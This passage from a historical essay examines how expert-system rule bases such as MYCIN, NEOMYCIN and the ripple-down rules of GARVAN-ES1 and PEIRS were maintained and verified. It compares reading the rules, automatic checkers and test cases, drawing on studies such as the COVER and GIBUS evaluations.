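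Most of the others mixed probability with the harm of missing a diagnosis. One rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that also infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered it. A weight could also reflect how far the author trusted the rule. A value of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20%, or that the author was only 20% sure of any connection.

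A simple calculation shows what the mixture hides. Let *p* be the probability that an organism is present, *M* the harm of leaving it untreated if it is, and *T* the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. Treatment is the better choice if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*T*, or *p* > *T*/(*T* + *M*). If *T* = 1, treatment is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.2 for a mild infection with *M* = 4, and when *p* is above 0.02 for a deadly one with *M* = 49. An organism with a 10% probability is therefore worth treating if the infection would be deadly, but not if it would be mild.

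Suppose a rule gives *Pseudomonas* a weight of 0.4, and hospital records show it in 10% of infected burns. The records do not prove the rule wrong, because the difference may be an allowance for danger, and nobody wrote down how large that allowance was. If a new antibiotic made *Pseudomonas* easy to treat, the weight should fall even if the bacterium remained just as common.

MYCIN's builders knew the certainty factor model had theoretical faults. They kept a single number for each rule partly because the program's decisions were good, and some of them preferred it to a sounder scheme that would have made experts estimate two or more quantities per rule. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986), in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, later assessed one of MYCIN's rules with decision theory, which treats probabilities and values separately. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty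 Factors to Belief Networks*, argue that networks based on probability theory overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. With either approach, an auditor can compare the probabilities with data and argue about the values separately.

### What a maintainer cannot see

Clancey (1982) reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. A maintainer who can read a rule but does not know its rationale cannot tell when it has stopped being true. For example, if chemists developed a form of tetracycline that did not bind to teeth, only a maintainer who knew the reason for the age limit would see that it need not apply to the new drug. Others would have to copy the limit or guess.

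Clancey describes a real case in which a form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the infection by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried the fungus to the Bay Area. A rule that links the disease to travel fails when conditions change like this, although a physician who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of the cases.

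The effects of an edit are also hard to foresee. Suppose three separate rules each link a different finding to the same organism, with a weight of 0.4. MYCIN combined positive weights *x* and *y* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so two of the findings give 0.64 and all three give 0.784. An editor might merge these into one rule that applies if any of the three findings is present. The new rule reads as the same medical statement, but it gives 0.4 whether the patient has one of the findings or all three.

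The meaning of an attribute could also drift. Rule authors came to use "significance" both for evidence of infection and for cultures free of contamination. MYCIN still performed correctly, but an editor who changed a rule with one meaning in mind might affect rules that relied on the other. Rule 500, which interprets the protein level in spinal fluid, was harder to understand. It assigns weights to four types of meningitis across five ranges of protein. The expert summarized it by saying that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis, but a physician new to MYCIN would see only the grid of numbers.

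It is difficult to say how serious this was in practice. Clancey reports that he needed many hours with the original authors to unravel the rules, but he did not count errors or time anyone's repairs. He was also preparing the rules for teaching, which demands more than maintenance does. MYCIN's own team more than doubled the rule base. That fits his account, because they knew the reasons behind the rules or could ask each other, and it suggests that the trouble starts when those people leave. The project's leaders accepted part of the criticism, conceding in *Major Lessons from This Work* that MYCIN's rules and tables did not separate causes from rules of thumb.

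### Writing the missing layers down

People can record the missing knowledge alongside the rules. TEIRESIAS already made experts type a reason for each new rule, which would have preserved the point about teeth. These typed reasons help human readers, but a program cannot draw inferences from them.

Clancey wanted the program to use the extra knowledge, and in 1980 he began to rebuild MYCIN as NEOMYCIN. He and his colleagues recorded Tim Beckett, a physician with a reputation as a good teacher, in interviews and in class. When a student kept asking whether gargling helped a sore throat, Beckett advised asking a few general questions first. The advice contained no medical facts, so it seemed possible to write down a strategy for diagnosis separately from the medical knowledge.

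NEOMYCIN's medical knowledge consists of labelled relations, for example that one condition causes another or is a type of it. Its strategy is in a separate set of "metarules" that mention no diseases. Under one metarule, the program pursues any unusual causes of a hypothesis. For bacterial meningitis, it looks up the unusual causes and finds the group that includes Rule 543's three bacteria. It finds that a low white-cell count would be relevant, but first asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, as a physician would. When a user asks WHY, NEOMYCIN can describe this plan.

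NEOMYCIN recorded strategy and structure but largely left out support. Clancey avoided "the bottomless pit of support explanations" partly because strategy and structure seemed limited enough to study exhaustively. NEOMYCIN could explain why a question about meningitis comes before one about steroids, but it had no comparable explanation for why tetracycline is bad for small children. A maintainer needs that kind of knowledge to tell whether a rule is still true.

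KADS, a method for designing expert systems developed mainly at the University of Amsterdam from the 1980s, made a similar separation routine. Developers separately describe the facts of the field, the kinds of inference that use those facts, and the tasks that put the inferences in order. They can then reuse a task description, such as the one for diagnosis, in another field. The facts can include tetracycline's effect on teeth, but only if someone thinks to ask the expert about it.

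### What the extra knowledge bought, and its price

There is little evidence that NEOMYCIN was better than MYCIN. In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, Clancey (1985) says that NEOMYCIN's conclusions were reasonably close to MYCIN's on the ten cases from MYCIN's blinded evaluation. NEOMYCIN had the harder job because it had to start from complaints such as a headache and consider competing explanations such as migraine. But Clancey had no formal, completed experiments to report, and none of his tests measured whether a newcomer could correct NEOMYCIN more easily than MYCIN.

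Clancey found an error in NEOMYCIN while considering how to prove that it would always reach the right diagnosis. A metarule was missing, so for some hypotheses the program never examined the broader categories above them. He could look for such a gap because NEOMYCIN's whole strategy was in one place, whereas MYCIN's was scattered through the conditions of hundreds of rules.

NEOMYCIN's metarules were a second body of knowledge to maintain. By 1986 there were 75 of them, grouped into 29 tasks, and they drew on about 170 kinds of relation. A new metarule tended to require a new relation, and somebody then had to classify the medical facts by it. Clancey and a colleague rewrote the program that applied the metarules, using rules in a logic language. The new version ran about ten times slower and was too obscure to read or maintain, so they went back to the original.

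The metarules also left some reasoning hidden, because their order often mattered and the program did not record why. Clancey admitted that there was "apparently no end to this criticism", since every new use of the knowledge required distinctions that nobody had needed before. Experts also have to become taxonomists of their own knowledge. Beckett, for example, sometimes did not distinguish a tumour from the damage it does, but NEOMYCIN's relations required that distinction.

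Reasoning from underlying causes took even more resources. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, call MYCIN "shallow" because it has no model of how diseases cause symptoms, but they add that systems with such models were usually too slow for large practical tasks. Clancey himself doubted that physicians diagnose by reasoning from causes, since many of the causal steps in an infection cannot be observed and physicians often infer them from the diagnosis. He also credited plain rules with being quick to write and test, and with making medical knowledge available for criticism, including his own.

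A recorded rationale can itself be wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. If a knowledge base had recorded that explanation as the rule's rationale, an editor who checked rules against their rationales might have deleted a good rule.

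## The case that upkeep depends on how corrections are made

Paul Compton helped maintain a medical expert system in Sydney during the 1980s. Like Clancey, he found that experts' rules leave out many of the reasons the rules are correct, but he did not try to write those reasons down. He came to think that experts cannot state their knowledge in a form that holds in every case, so maintainers should ask them only to judge one case at a time, which they do well.

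### A system that nobody could finish

GARVAN-ES1 was an expert system that added comments to thyroid blood-test reports to help general practitioners interpret them. It went into routine use at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in 1984. Gaines and Compton say in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

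The system's task and the laboratory equipment that supplied the results did not change during the project. Even so, Menzies (1996) reports in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that there was always another major conceptual error to fix and another significant addition to make. The growth of the rule base fitted either a straight line or a curve that rose more and more slowly, and the system went out of use before there was enough data to tell which.

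Knowledge that a program learns from data may also grow like this. Menzies cites experiments by Catlett, who had a program learn decision trees for 11 problems, using either all the available cases or a random half of them. Using all the cases cut the error by an average of only 0.97% but made the trees 53% larger.

Adding rules to systems like GARVAN-ES1 was easy, as Compton and his co-authors acknowledge in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, but the systems still became as hard to maintain as other software. Menzies says rules that began as simple, separate pieces of knowledge became complicated and confusing. *Thyroid Hormone Rules*, a rule file from November 1989, shows how complicated and confusing they could become. The file does not name its system, but it uses GARVAN-ES1's attributes, and its rules give the same numbered diagnosis for one of the patients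 that Gaines and Compton describe.

Rule 21200 in that file concerns patients who take the thyroid hormone thyroxine. If their hormone levels are clearly raised and they have little TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, they are probably taking too much. The rule expresses this with 19 tests joined by "and" and "or". It checks three times whether the patient takes thyroxine, once in each of three alternatives, though one check would be enough. Some of its tests use abbreviations that other rules define. To find out what "ethy_utsh" means, a reader has to look up Rule 12000, which in turn uses "hithy", an abbreviation defined in two further rules.

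Rule 21210 covers patients whose levels are only slightly raised. It starts with almost the same conditions as Rule 21200 but, unlike that rule, can apply to some patients who have no TSH result. The file does not record whether a physician wanted that distinction or somebody edited one rule and forgot the other.

Five rules carry the note "possibly wrong see ken", so the maintainers were evidently relying on a colleague's memory. In Rule 10550, one alternative requires the same test result to be both missing and normal, probably because somebody typed FT4 for TT4. The slip is harmless because Rule 10540 covers the patients it would otherwise leave out, but an editor would have to compare the two rules to know that.

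### Why good reasons make bad rules

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, trace GARVAN-ES1's maintenance problems to how experts respond when asked for their knowledge. In their view, experts justify their decisions and never report how they reached them. The justification varies with the context. It is accurate in the context where the expert gave it, and problems begin when someone uses it outside that context.

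*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) gives the example of someone who has to tell a frog from a leopard and might say that the frog croaks. That reason is enough to distinguish a frog from a leopard, but toads croak too. A rule that any croaking animal is a frog would therefore misclassify toads, because it records the person's answer without the comparison they were asked to make.

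*Thyroid Hormone Rules* includes a rule that concludes a patient is pregnant if she is between 14 and 47 and her blood sample came from a particular source. The source was presumably a maternity hospital, where the assumption would usually be right. Anyone who copied the rule to another laboratory without knowing this would wrongly classify many women as pregnant.

Experts may not even agree with knowledge they wrote down themselves. Menzies describes a study by Shaw in which geologists built knowledge bases on the same subject and reviewed them twelve weeks later. One geologist understood only about three-fifths of her own earlier work. One expert understood 31.2% of another's knowledge base and agreed with 8.3% of it. Menzies chose these results as examples, so they may be extreme, but they cast doubt on whether an expert can check a rule base by reading it.

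Clancey's remedy was to record more knowledge, which also left more to maintain. Menzies (1999) writes in *Knowledge maintenance* that most research on upkeep ignores this problem. Compton proposed a way to keep the context of each rule with less work, by storing the case that had prompted it.

### How ripple-down rules work

Compton and Jansen called their method ripple-down rules. In its pure form, nobody ever edits or deletes a rule. The rule base starts with a default conclusion that applies to every case, and each later rule corrects a wrong conclusion:

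1. The program runs a case through the rules, and an expert looks at the conclusion.
2. If it is wrong, the expert enters the right one.
3. The program finds the rule that gave the wrong conclusion and lists the differences between the new case and the case stored with that rule.
4. The expert chooses one or more of these differences as the conditions of a new rule.
5. The program attaches the new rule at the point where the case's path through the rules ended, and stores the new case with it.

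Gaines and Compton give an example from a version of GARVAN-ES1 that Compton rebuilt in this way. Three of the patients had low values for T3 and FTI, which are both measures of thyroid hormone. They differed in other respects, including these:

| Case | TSH | Other illness | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | normal | yes | 32 |
| 25 | high | no | 11 |
| 41 | high | yes | 15 |

The default conclusion was that the patient had no thyroid disorder. Case 2 prompted a rule that low T3 and low FTI mean diagnosis 32. Case 25 met the same conditions, so the system wrongly gave it diagnosis 32 too. A new rule then made an exception for patients with high TSH, to separate case 25 from case 2.

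Case 41 also had high TSH and therefore received diagnosis 11, when it should have received 15. The differences between this patient and the one in case 25 included the other illness and a TSH value that was only just high. The expert chose the illness. Leaving out rules that do not affect these patients, the result was:

- No thyroid disorder,
  - except that low T3 and low FTI mean diagnosis 32,
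    - except that high TSH means diagnosis 11,
      - except that another illness means diagnosis 15.

The patient in case 2 is also ill. In an ordinary rule base, a rule that illness means diagnosis 15 would apply to her, and the maintainer would have to notice the clash and add more conditions. Here the program never tries the new rule on case 2, because her TSH is normal and her path ends one level higher. Case 25 does reach the new rule, but that patient has no other illness and keeps diagnosis 11.

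The same reasoning works for a tree of any size. Write *r*(*x*) for the rule that gives case *x* its conclusion, and suppose that an expert adds a rule with condition *C* to correct case *n*. The new rule can change the conclusion for *x* only if *r*(*x*) = *r*(*n*) and *C* is true of *x*. Each stored case gets its conclusion from its own rule, so the only stored case whose conclusion could change is the one that belongs to *r*(*n*). The expert has to choose a *C* that is false of that case. Every stored case therefore keeps its conclusion after each addition, and so after any number of additions.

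A rule can also have an alternative, which the program tries when the rule's conditions fail. A fourth patient, case 79, had low T3 and FTI but no TSH result, so the rule about high TSH did not apply and the system gave diagnosis 32. The expert attached the correction beside the TSH rule, as its alternative, instead of beneath it. The correction could affect only patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 32 from the same rule as case 2.

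The guarantee covers only the cases that the program has stored. Suppose the TSH rule had correctly given diagnosis 11 to a hundred patients, ten of whom had another illness that did not affect their diagnosis. The exception for case 41 would now give those ten the wrong answer, and no stored case would reveal the error. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, accordingly describes the method's validation as "not total".

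The original method gives each case a single conclusion, but a laboratory report may need separate comments on the patient's thyroid and kidneys. A later version therefore allows several conclusions per case. A new rule can then apply to many stored cases, and the expert has to exclude every case that its conclusion does not fit. Kang, Preston and Compton explain in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that the program shows these cases one at a time because a single feature may not exclude them all. For example, if a new patient has a fever and a cough, one stored patient may have only the fever and another only the cough. The expert chooses the cough to exclude the first stored patient and then the fever to exclude the second. Compton and colleagues were surprised that two or three stored cases were usually enough to make a rule precise.

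### The record in pathology laboratories

Compton's rebuilt version of GARVAN-ES1 had about 550 rules, which were simpler than the original 650. Gaines and Compton say that the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour, or roughly forty times as many in an eight-hour day. Some of the gain probably came from doing the job a second time, since the original builders had to work out the medical knowledge as they went and the later work could draw on what they had learned.

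PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, was a better test because it covered much more than the thyroid. It wrote comments on laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, says a trainee pathologist built about 200 rules before the system went live and that it ended with about 2,000. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day.

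Kang and colleagues stress that the expert added every rule without help from a programmer, whom the project needed only to set up the data at the start. According to Menzies, upkeep took a few minutes a day and the diagnoses were 99% accurate. The hospital had no equivalent system built from ordinary rules, and its earlier automatic comments were generic messages about abnormal results. PEIRS therefore shows that a pathologist could maintain a large rule base in this way, but not how much worse another method would have done with the same staff. It went out of use because a new hospital information system could not exchange cases with it, not because the rules had become unmanageable.

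Members of the PEIRS group and their associates then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to laboratories. Most of the later evidence comes from its customers. Compton, Peters and colleagues report in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006) that one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while its systems interpreted 6 million cases. That is about 550 rules a month, or one for every 375 cases.

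In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), Compton and three co-authors examined several years of the company's logs of user activity. Experts kept adding knowledge for years, and could do so very quickly however large or old the knowledge base was. This result matters most for Compton's position because the usual complaint about rule bases was that each addition took longer than the last.

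*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a knowledge base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes per rule, which is consistent with the minute or two that the appendix reports as typical for pathologists.

Several of these studies' authors worked for the company, and Compton has a small shareholding in it, which the appendix discloses. The logs are more objective than the authors' impressions, but they record only how long people took to enter rules. According to the appendix, a pathologist who starts entering a rule has already spotted the features that make the conclusion wrong. The two minutes therefore exclude the time spent noticing the error and thinking about it, and they don't measure whether the new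 rule was right.

The authors assume that experts kept adding rules because the knowledge needed to change and the software made changes easy. Some of the added rules may also have corrected earlier ones that were too broad, in which case the steady growth would partly be a sign that the earlier rules were poor.

It is also unclear how well the method transfers to new settings. The appendix lists uses including online retailing, advice to pharmacists and the cleaning of address data. In all but one of the cases its author knew of, someone who had already worked with ripple-down rules had promoted them. The appendix presents this as a reason to give more people experience of the method, but it could also mean that the method needs an enthusiast.

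Kang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated human expert, so they did not have to rely on customers. The simulated expert was a set of rules that a program had learned from a complete set of cases. They then built a ripple-down system from nothing, adding a rule whenever the system disagreed with the simulated expert. They did this for thyroid reports, a chess endgame and noughts and crosses, using nine random orders of the cases and keeping a quarter of the cases for testing.

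The errors on the test cases were similar to those of a learning program that could use all the earlier cases at once, although that program did slightly better after many cases. So correcting mistakes in the order they arise need not produce a much worse rule base. But the simulated expert had to choose sensible conditions, because rules with randomly chosen conditions performed worse. The experiment also assumed that the expert noticed every mistake.

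### When nobody notices the mistake

A ripple-down system improves only when somebody notices a wrong conclusion. At St Vincent's, a pathologist checked the comments that PEIRS wrote. Among Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers, over 80% of patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*. The appendix presents this as a benefit, and laboratories can decide how much checking each kind of report needs. But an error in an unchecked report prompts a new rule only if someone, such as the patient's physician, later questions it.

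One alternative is to look for gaps before they cause errors, as ONCOCIN's checker did. Compton and colleagues think this is of little use in practice, because most of the possible combinations of test results may never occur, and experts' answers become speculative when they are asked about patients unlike any they have seen. On this view, an expert who fills in the missing rows of a table is supplying the least reliable kind of knowledge.

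The researchers tried instead to have the system flag cases that needed an expert's help. For each path through the rules, the program recorded the values that had occurred for each attribute and issued a warning when a new case had a value outside that record. In an early trial, they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program gave a warning for every case it got wrong, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. That would still spare an expert from checking more than half of the output.

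Larger tests with simulated experts were less encouraging, since the warnings caught many errors but not all. This was partly because the program checked each attribute separately. Suppose the earlier patients on some path were a healthy 20-year-old and an 80-year-old with kidney failure. A 20-year-old with kidney failure would cause no warning, because that age and that illness had both appeared on the path before, though never together.

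### Patches on patches

Because each exception applies only in its own branch, experts may have to enter the same knowledge many times. If a laboratory learned that a new drug made TSH results unreliable, it would need an exception under every rule that relied on TSH. In an ordinary rule base, one rule could mark the result as unreliable, and all the other rules could use that fact. Menzies points out that basic ripple-down rules cannot do this, because no rule can supply a fact to another.

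Richards gives an example in which five rules identify five animals. If the expert later wants the system to also report whether each animal is an amphibian or a mammal, the single-conclusion version needs an exception for every animal, making ten rules. The version that allows several conclusions needs eight. But allowing several conclusions does not always save work. If the expert had planned to report both from the start, five single-conclusion rules would have been enough.

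The ban on editing can also preserve a poor rule. In Richards's example, an expert first defines a leopard as an animal with black spots. When a spotted toad appears, the expert adds an exception for animals with short back legs. The system now defines a leopard, in effect, as a spotted animal without short back legs. It gives the right answer for both animals, but a zoologist would not describe a leopard that way. Gaines and Compton accept that an expert could edit the original rule instead, but they advise against it because the expert would have to consider more cases, including those that fall under the rule above, and would have more chances to make a mistake.

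The containment argument also depends on each case following the same path every time, apart from the correction. This is harder to ensure when a system has to build something, as XCON did, than when it only has to classify something, because one choice affects the next and the program may go through its rules many times. Compton and colleagues had proposed a method for such tasks but had not yet tested it. To maintain XCON, Digital's engineers instead reorganized its rules under a method called RIME.

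Ripple-down rules made upkeep easy by having experts check one case against another, so nobody had to understand the whole rule base. The last rule in the thyroid example, that another illness means diagnosis 15, is short, but it is false on its own. To judge it, a reader needs the three conditions above it and, in a deeper tree, all the alternatives that failed along the way. The software can display that path for any one patient, but an auditor who wanted to know what the system would conclude about every patient with high TSH would have to collect rules from all over the tree and work out the path to each.

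## How errors in rule bases were actually found

A pathologist could add a ripple-down rule in two minutes, but only after noticing that a conclusion was wrong. In any rule base, someone has to find the mistake first, by reading the rules, running a checking program over them, trying the system on test cases, or waiting for it to go wrong in use.

Inspection, which meant reading through the rules, was the most common method in O'Leary's survey of business-system developers, cited by Preece. Preece considers it arguably the least reliable method too, because it is little more than proof-reading, often by an expert who does not know the formal language. O'Keefe and O'Leary doubted that written rules made verification much easier. They wrote that a small rule-based program may be easier to verify than a large FORTRAN program, but that large expert systems run into the same problems as any other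 large software.

Preece, Talbot and Vignollet report in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* that developers spent their whole validation budget, and sometimes more, and still found the work difficult. Few developers used automatic checkers, partly because hardly anyone had measured whether the checkers worked. Most of the existing measurements come from five studies from the 1990s.

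### What people catch by reading

Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, of the American contractor SAIC, tested how well people find faults in a knowledge base. Their report, *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, describes a three-day experiment with 20 people from nuclear utilities, a federal training centre, a university and engineering companies. The researchers planted faults in two real expert systems, one that tracked emergency procedures at a boiling-water reactor and one that assessed the safety of a pressurized-water reactor.

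Ten people worked on each system. All learned the same four methods, which involved either tracing each requirement to the part of the knowledge base that met it or examining the knowledge base directly. Half worked by hand, and the other half also had the results of an automatic checker.

Preece reports that the groups with a checker's results found almost twice as many faults as the groups without, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. People who had results from VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the planted faults. The researchers also simulated the results of MetaCheck, a hypothetical better checker with extra engineering information about the systems, and people who had those results found 69%. If "almost twice" refers to the average of 59% and 69%, the people working by hand found about a third of the faults.

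Each group had only five people, although the groups had similar experience of nuclear engineering and software. The experiment suggests that readers do much better when something points them to suspicious places. It does not measure what a checker would achieve without a reader, because the people with a checker's results were still reading the rules.

Finding faults by reading rules is hard partly because a fault may not be visible in any single rule. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, examined a prototype supplied by NASA. Its 104 rules diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the shuttle. The program itself had real faults, and nobody had tested it exhaustively.

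Seventy-two of the rules have nearly the same form. Each compares a command, such as a turn in one direction, with the thrusters that the electronics actually fired. Some of them apply when a gyroscope is steadying the astronaut, and these should all require the automatic attitude hold to be on. Four of them mistakenly require it to be off. Each of the four looks sensible on its own, and a reader can notice the mistake only by comparing the rule with its neighbours. Rushby and Crow blame the rule language, which made the programmers write out dozens of near-copies by hand.

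Other problems lay outside the rules. Rushby and Crow could not confirm, by reasoning from the rules, that the program carried out its steps in the right order, even though it mostly behaved correctly when they ran it. Experiments showed that it worked only because their version of the rule language happened to give priority to rules that came earlier in the file. The language's manual warned programmers not to rely on this, and certain rearrangements of the rules made the program fail completely.

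Rushby and Crow concluded that it is "a dangerous delusion" to think people can understand such programs without knowing how the engine runs them. They wrote their own version in BASIC, partly to check that they had understood the original. It took about 100 lines, compared with nearly 1,500 for the rules it replaced. But they also thought NASA's program was a poor use of rules, because most of it carried out a fixed sequence of steps, like Davis and King's addition example.

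People may not notice a system's mistakes even when they understand the system. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some people saw only its predictions, while others also saw its weight for each feature.

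People who could see the workings of the two-feature formula were better at predicting its output. But when the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were less able to detect and correct the mistake than people who could not see the workings. The researchers suspect that people who saw the workings had too much information to take in.

The participants were not property experts, and an infectious-disease specialist brings far more knowledge to a rule about meningitis. The formula also came from data, although it was simpler than most rule bases. Still, the case for readable rules assumes that people who can follow a system's reasoning are better at spotting its errors, and in these experiments they were worse.

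### What automatic checks found in finished systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems whose developers considered them finished. The developers had typically tested them on many real and invented cases, and had delivered all of them to their users. COVER nevertheless led to genuine errors in every one. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, lists the anomalies for four of the systems, and the paper by Preece and colleagues gives the number of rules:

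| System | Purpose | Rules | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing faults in NASA's backpack | 105 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | Choosing an adhesive tape | 150 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care | 350 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | Diagnosing faults for Bell Canada | 550 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

Some of the errors came from rules that were reasonable on their own but conflicted with each other. One DISPLAN rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another set every category in the home assessment to "irrelevant" for these patients. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the system gave it two values when it could have only one. Someone reading the rules would have noticed the conflict only if they remembered that "going home" was on the list of categories.

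Another DISPLAN error was a redundant rule. Under an old rule, a lucid patient had no problem with their mental state. Somebody later introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment and added two rules for it. One made the mental-state assessment irrelevant for lucid patients, and under the other, an irrelevant category could not be a problem. Together, they led to the same conclusion as the old rule, which nobody had removed. The redundancy did not change the system's answers, but it was a sign that the maintainers had not finished adding the new idea to the rule base.

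COVER also raised false alarms. In DMS1, it asked for a rule to cover a case in which a fuse had not blown but the technician had replaced it anyway. Anyone who repairs equipment would know that this case does not arise. Preece and Shinghal found that three kinds of report were the least likely to indicate an error:

- A general rule covered the same cases as a more specific one, but the engine would always choose the specific one.
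- The designers had deliberately written rules that formed a loop.
- A rule was "missing" for a situation in which the system was supposed to do nothing.

The most useful checks, which also took the least work, scanned for inputs that no rule used, conditions that nothing could satisfy, and conclusions that no other rule used and that weren't part of the system's output. These anomalies were common and usually turned out to be errors.

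Rushby and Crow had already studied NASA's program, so what COVER found can be compared with what test cases found in the same rules. COVER detected the mistake about the attitude hold because somebody had declared that the hold could not be off while the gyroscope was in control. This meant that the faulty rule could never fire, so an astronaut would never have seen its warning that the hold had failed to correct a roll.

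Rushby and Crow had also divided the program's possible inputs into 11 classes, each of which the program should treat uniformly, and run thousands of test cases. The program went wrong in four classes. If there was no command, it ran forever. If there were two commands at once, it reported, without testing anything, that everything was working. In the other two classes, it announced one kind of failure before it had finished testing, and then recovered.

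The program's documentation said that only one command would arrive at a time, but no rule checked this. COVER missed that gap and reported no deficiencies in the system. The static checks and the test runs therefore found largely different faults. Nobody knows how many faults both methods missed, because these were real faults and no complete list of them existed.

### Checkers and test cases compared

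To measure what share of faults a method finds, researchers have to plant the faults themselves. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai did this at the University of Minnesota with a 41-rule system for manufacturing computer chips. Some of the planted faults imitated specification mistakes, and others imitated design or programming mistakes.

They compared a simple checker with several ways of testing by hand. Structure-based testing chooses cases that exercise each part of the rule base. Function-based testing chooses cases according to what the system is supposed to do. Preece gives the percentage of faults that each method found:

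| Origin of fault | Automatic checker | Structure-based testing | Function-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 38% | 54% | 75% |
| Design | 27% | 68% | 92% |
| Programming | 19% | 74% | 62% |

The checker did worst on every kind of fault, but it could only compare rules two at a time. The testers also had an unusual advantage, because the system was small enough to test on every possible input. Preece therefore thinks the results are weak evidence about larger systems or better checkers. The researchers did not report which faults more than one method had found, so readers cannot tell whether the checker caught anything the testers missed.

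Preece, Talbot and Vignollet ran their own comparison at the University of Savoie in France, using a larger system called GIBUS. It has 207 rules and monitors the batteries of low-orbit satellites for the European Space Agency. In extreme cases, a battery that discharges too far can produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite.

Several people with experience of debugging expert systems independently wrote three sets of about 25 plausible faults each, making 77 in total. They did not take into account what the tools could detect. The researchers put each set into a separate copy of GIBUS and tried three tools on every copy:

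- A consistency checker, SACCO, looked for faults such as duplicate rules, malformed conditions and illegal values.
- A simple completeness checker compared the role of each attribute with the role it should have. If somebody deletes the only rule that concludes an attribute, for example, that attribute starts to look like an input.
- A testing tool, SYCOJET, generated sets of 14, 29 and 38 test cases. The largest set was meant to exercise 46% of the rules.

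Together, the tools led the researchers to 55 of the 77 faults, or 71%. The share ranged from 61.5% to 84.6% across the three copies.

| Type of fault | Planted | Found by any tool | Consistency checker | Test cases | Completeness checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing or editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
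| Wrong value in words | 14 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, missing or extra condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 77 | 55 | 30 | 25 | 26 |

SACCO found 39% of the faults in GIBUS, and the checker in the Minnesota study found between 19% and 38%. Preece and colleagues say that their results for the checkers seem to contradict the Minnesota study, but these scores are not very far apart. The results for testing differ more: it found 32% of the faults in GIBUS but between 54% and 92% in Minnesota. The most likely reason is that the GIBUS test cases exercised less than half of the rules. As a rule base grows, thorough testing gets harder much faster than simple checking does.

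More test cases did not always reveal more faults. In one copy of GIBUS, the set of 38 cases revealed fewer faults than the set of 29, and Preece and colleagues could not explain why.

Preece and colleagues stress that the tools complemented each other. Their tables show that 31 of the 55 faults turned up with only one tool. The completeness checker alone found 13, the test cases alone found 10, and SACCO alone found 8. More than one tool found the other 24, a number the researchers call "quite small" although it is 44% of the total.

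Overlap between methods can also mislead a maintainer about how many faults remain. If one method finds *a* faults, another finds *b*, and *c* are common to both, a standard estimate of the total is *ab*/*c*. SACCO found 30 faults, the test cases found 25, and 13 were common to both, which gives an estimate of about 58. The true total was 77. The estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but both methods were poor at detecting wrong numbers and deleted rules.

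The wrong numbers were the most worrying gap, since only one of the ten was found. Neither checker could detect them, just as ONCOCIN's checker would have missed a mistyped dose. Test cases can detect them, but only if the values are well chosen. Suppose a rule should warn when a battery is hotter than 30 degrees, but somebody has typed 35. The rule gives the wrong answer only between those two temperatures. If three test cases reach the rule, each with a random temperature between 0 and 100, the chance that at least one exposes the error is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A tester who tried a value just above 30 would find it. SYCOJET could choose values at the limits of their permitted range, but the researchers used only its random setting.

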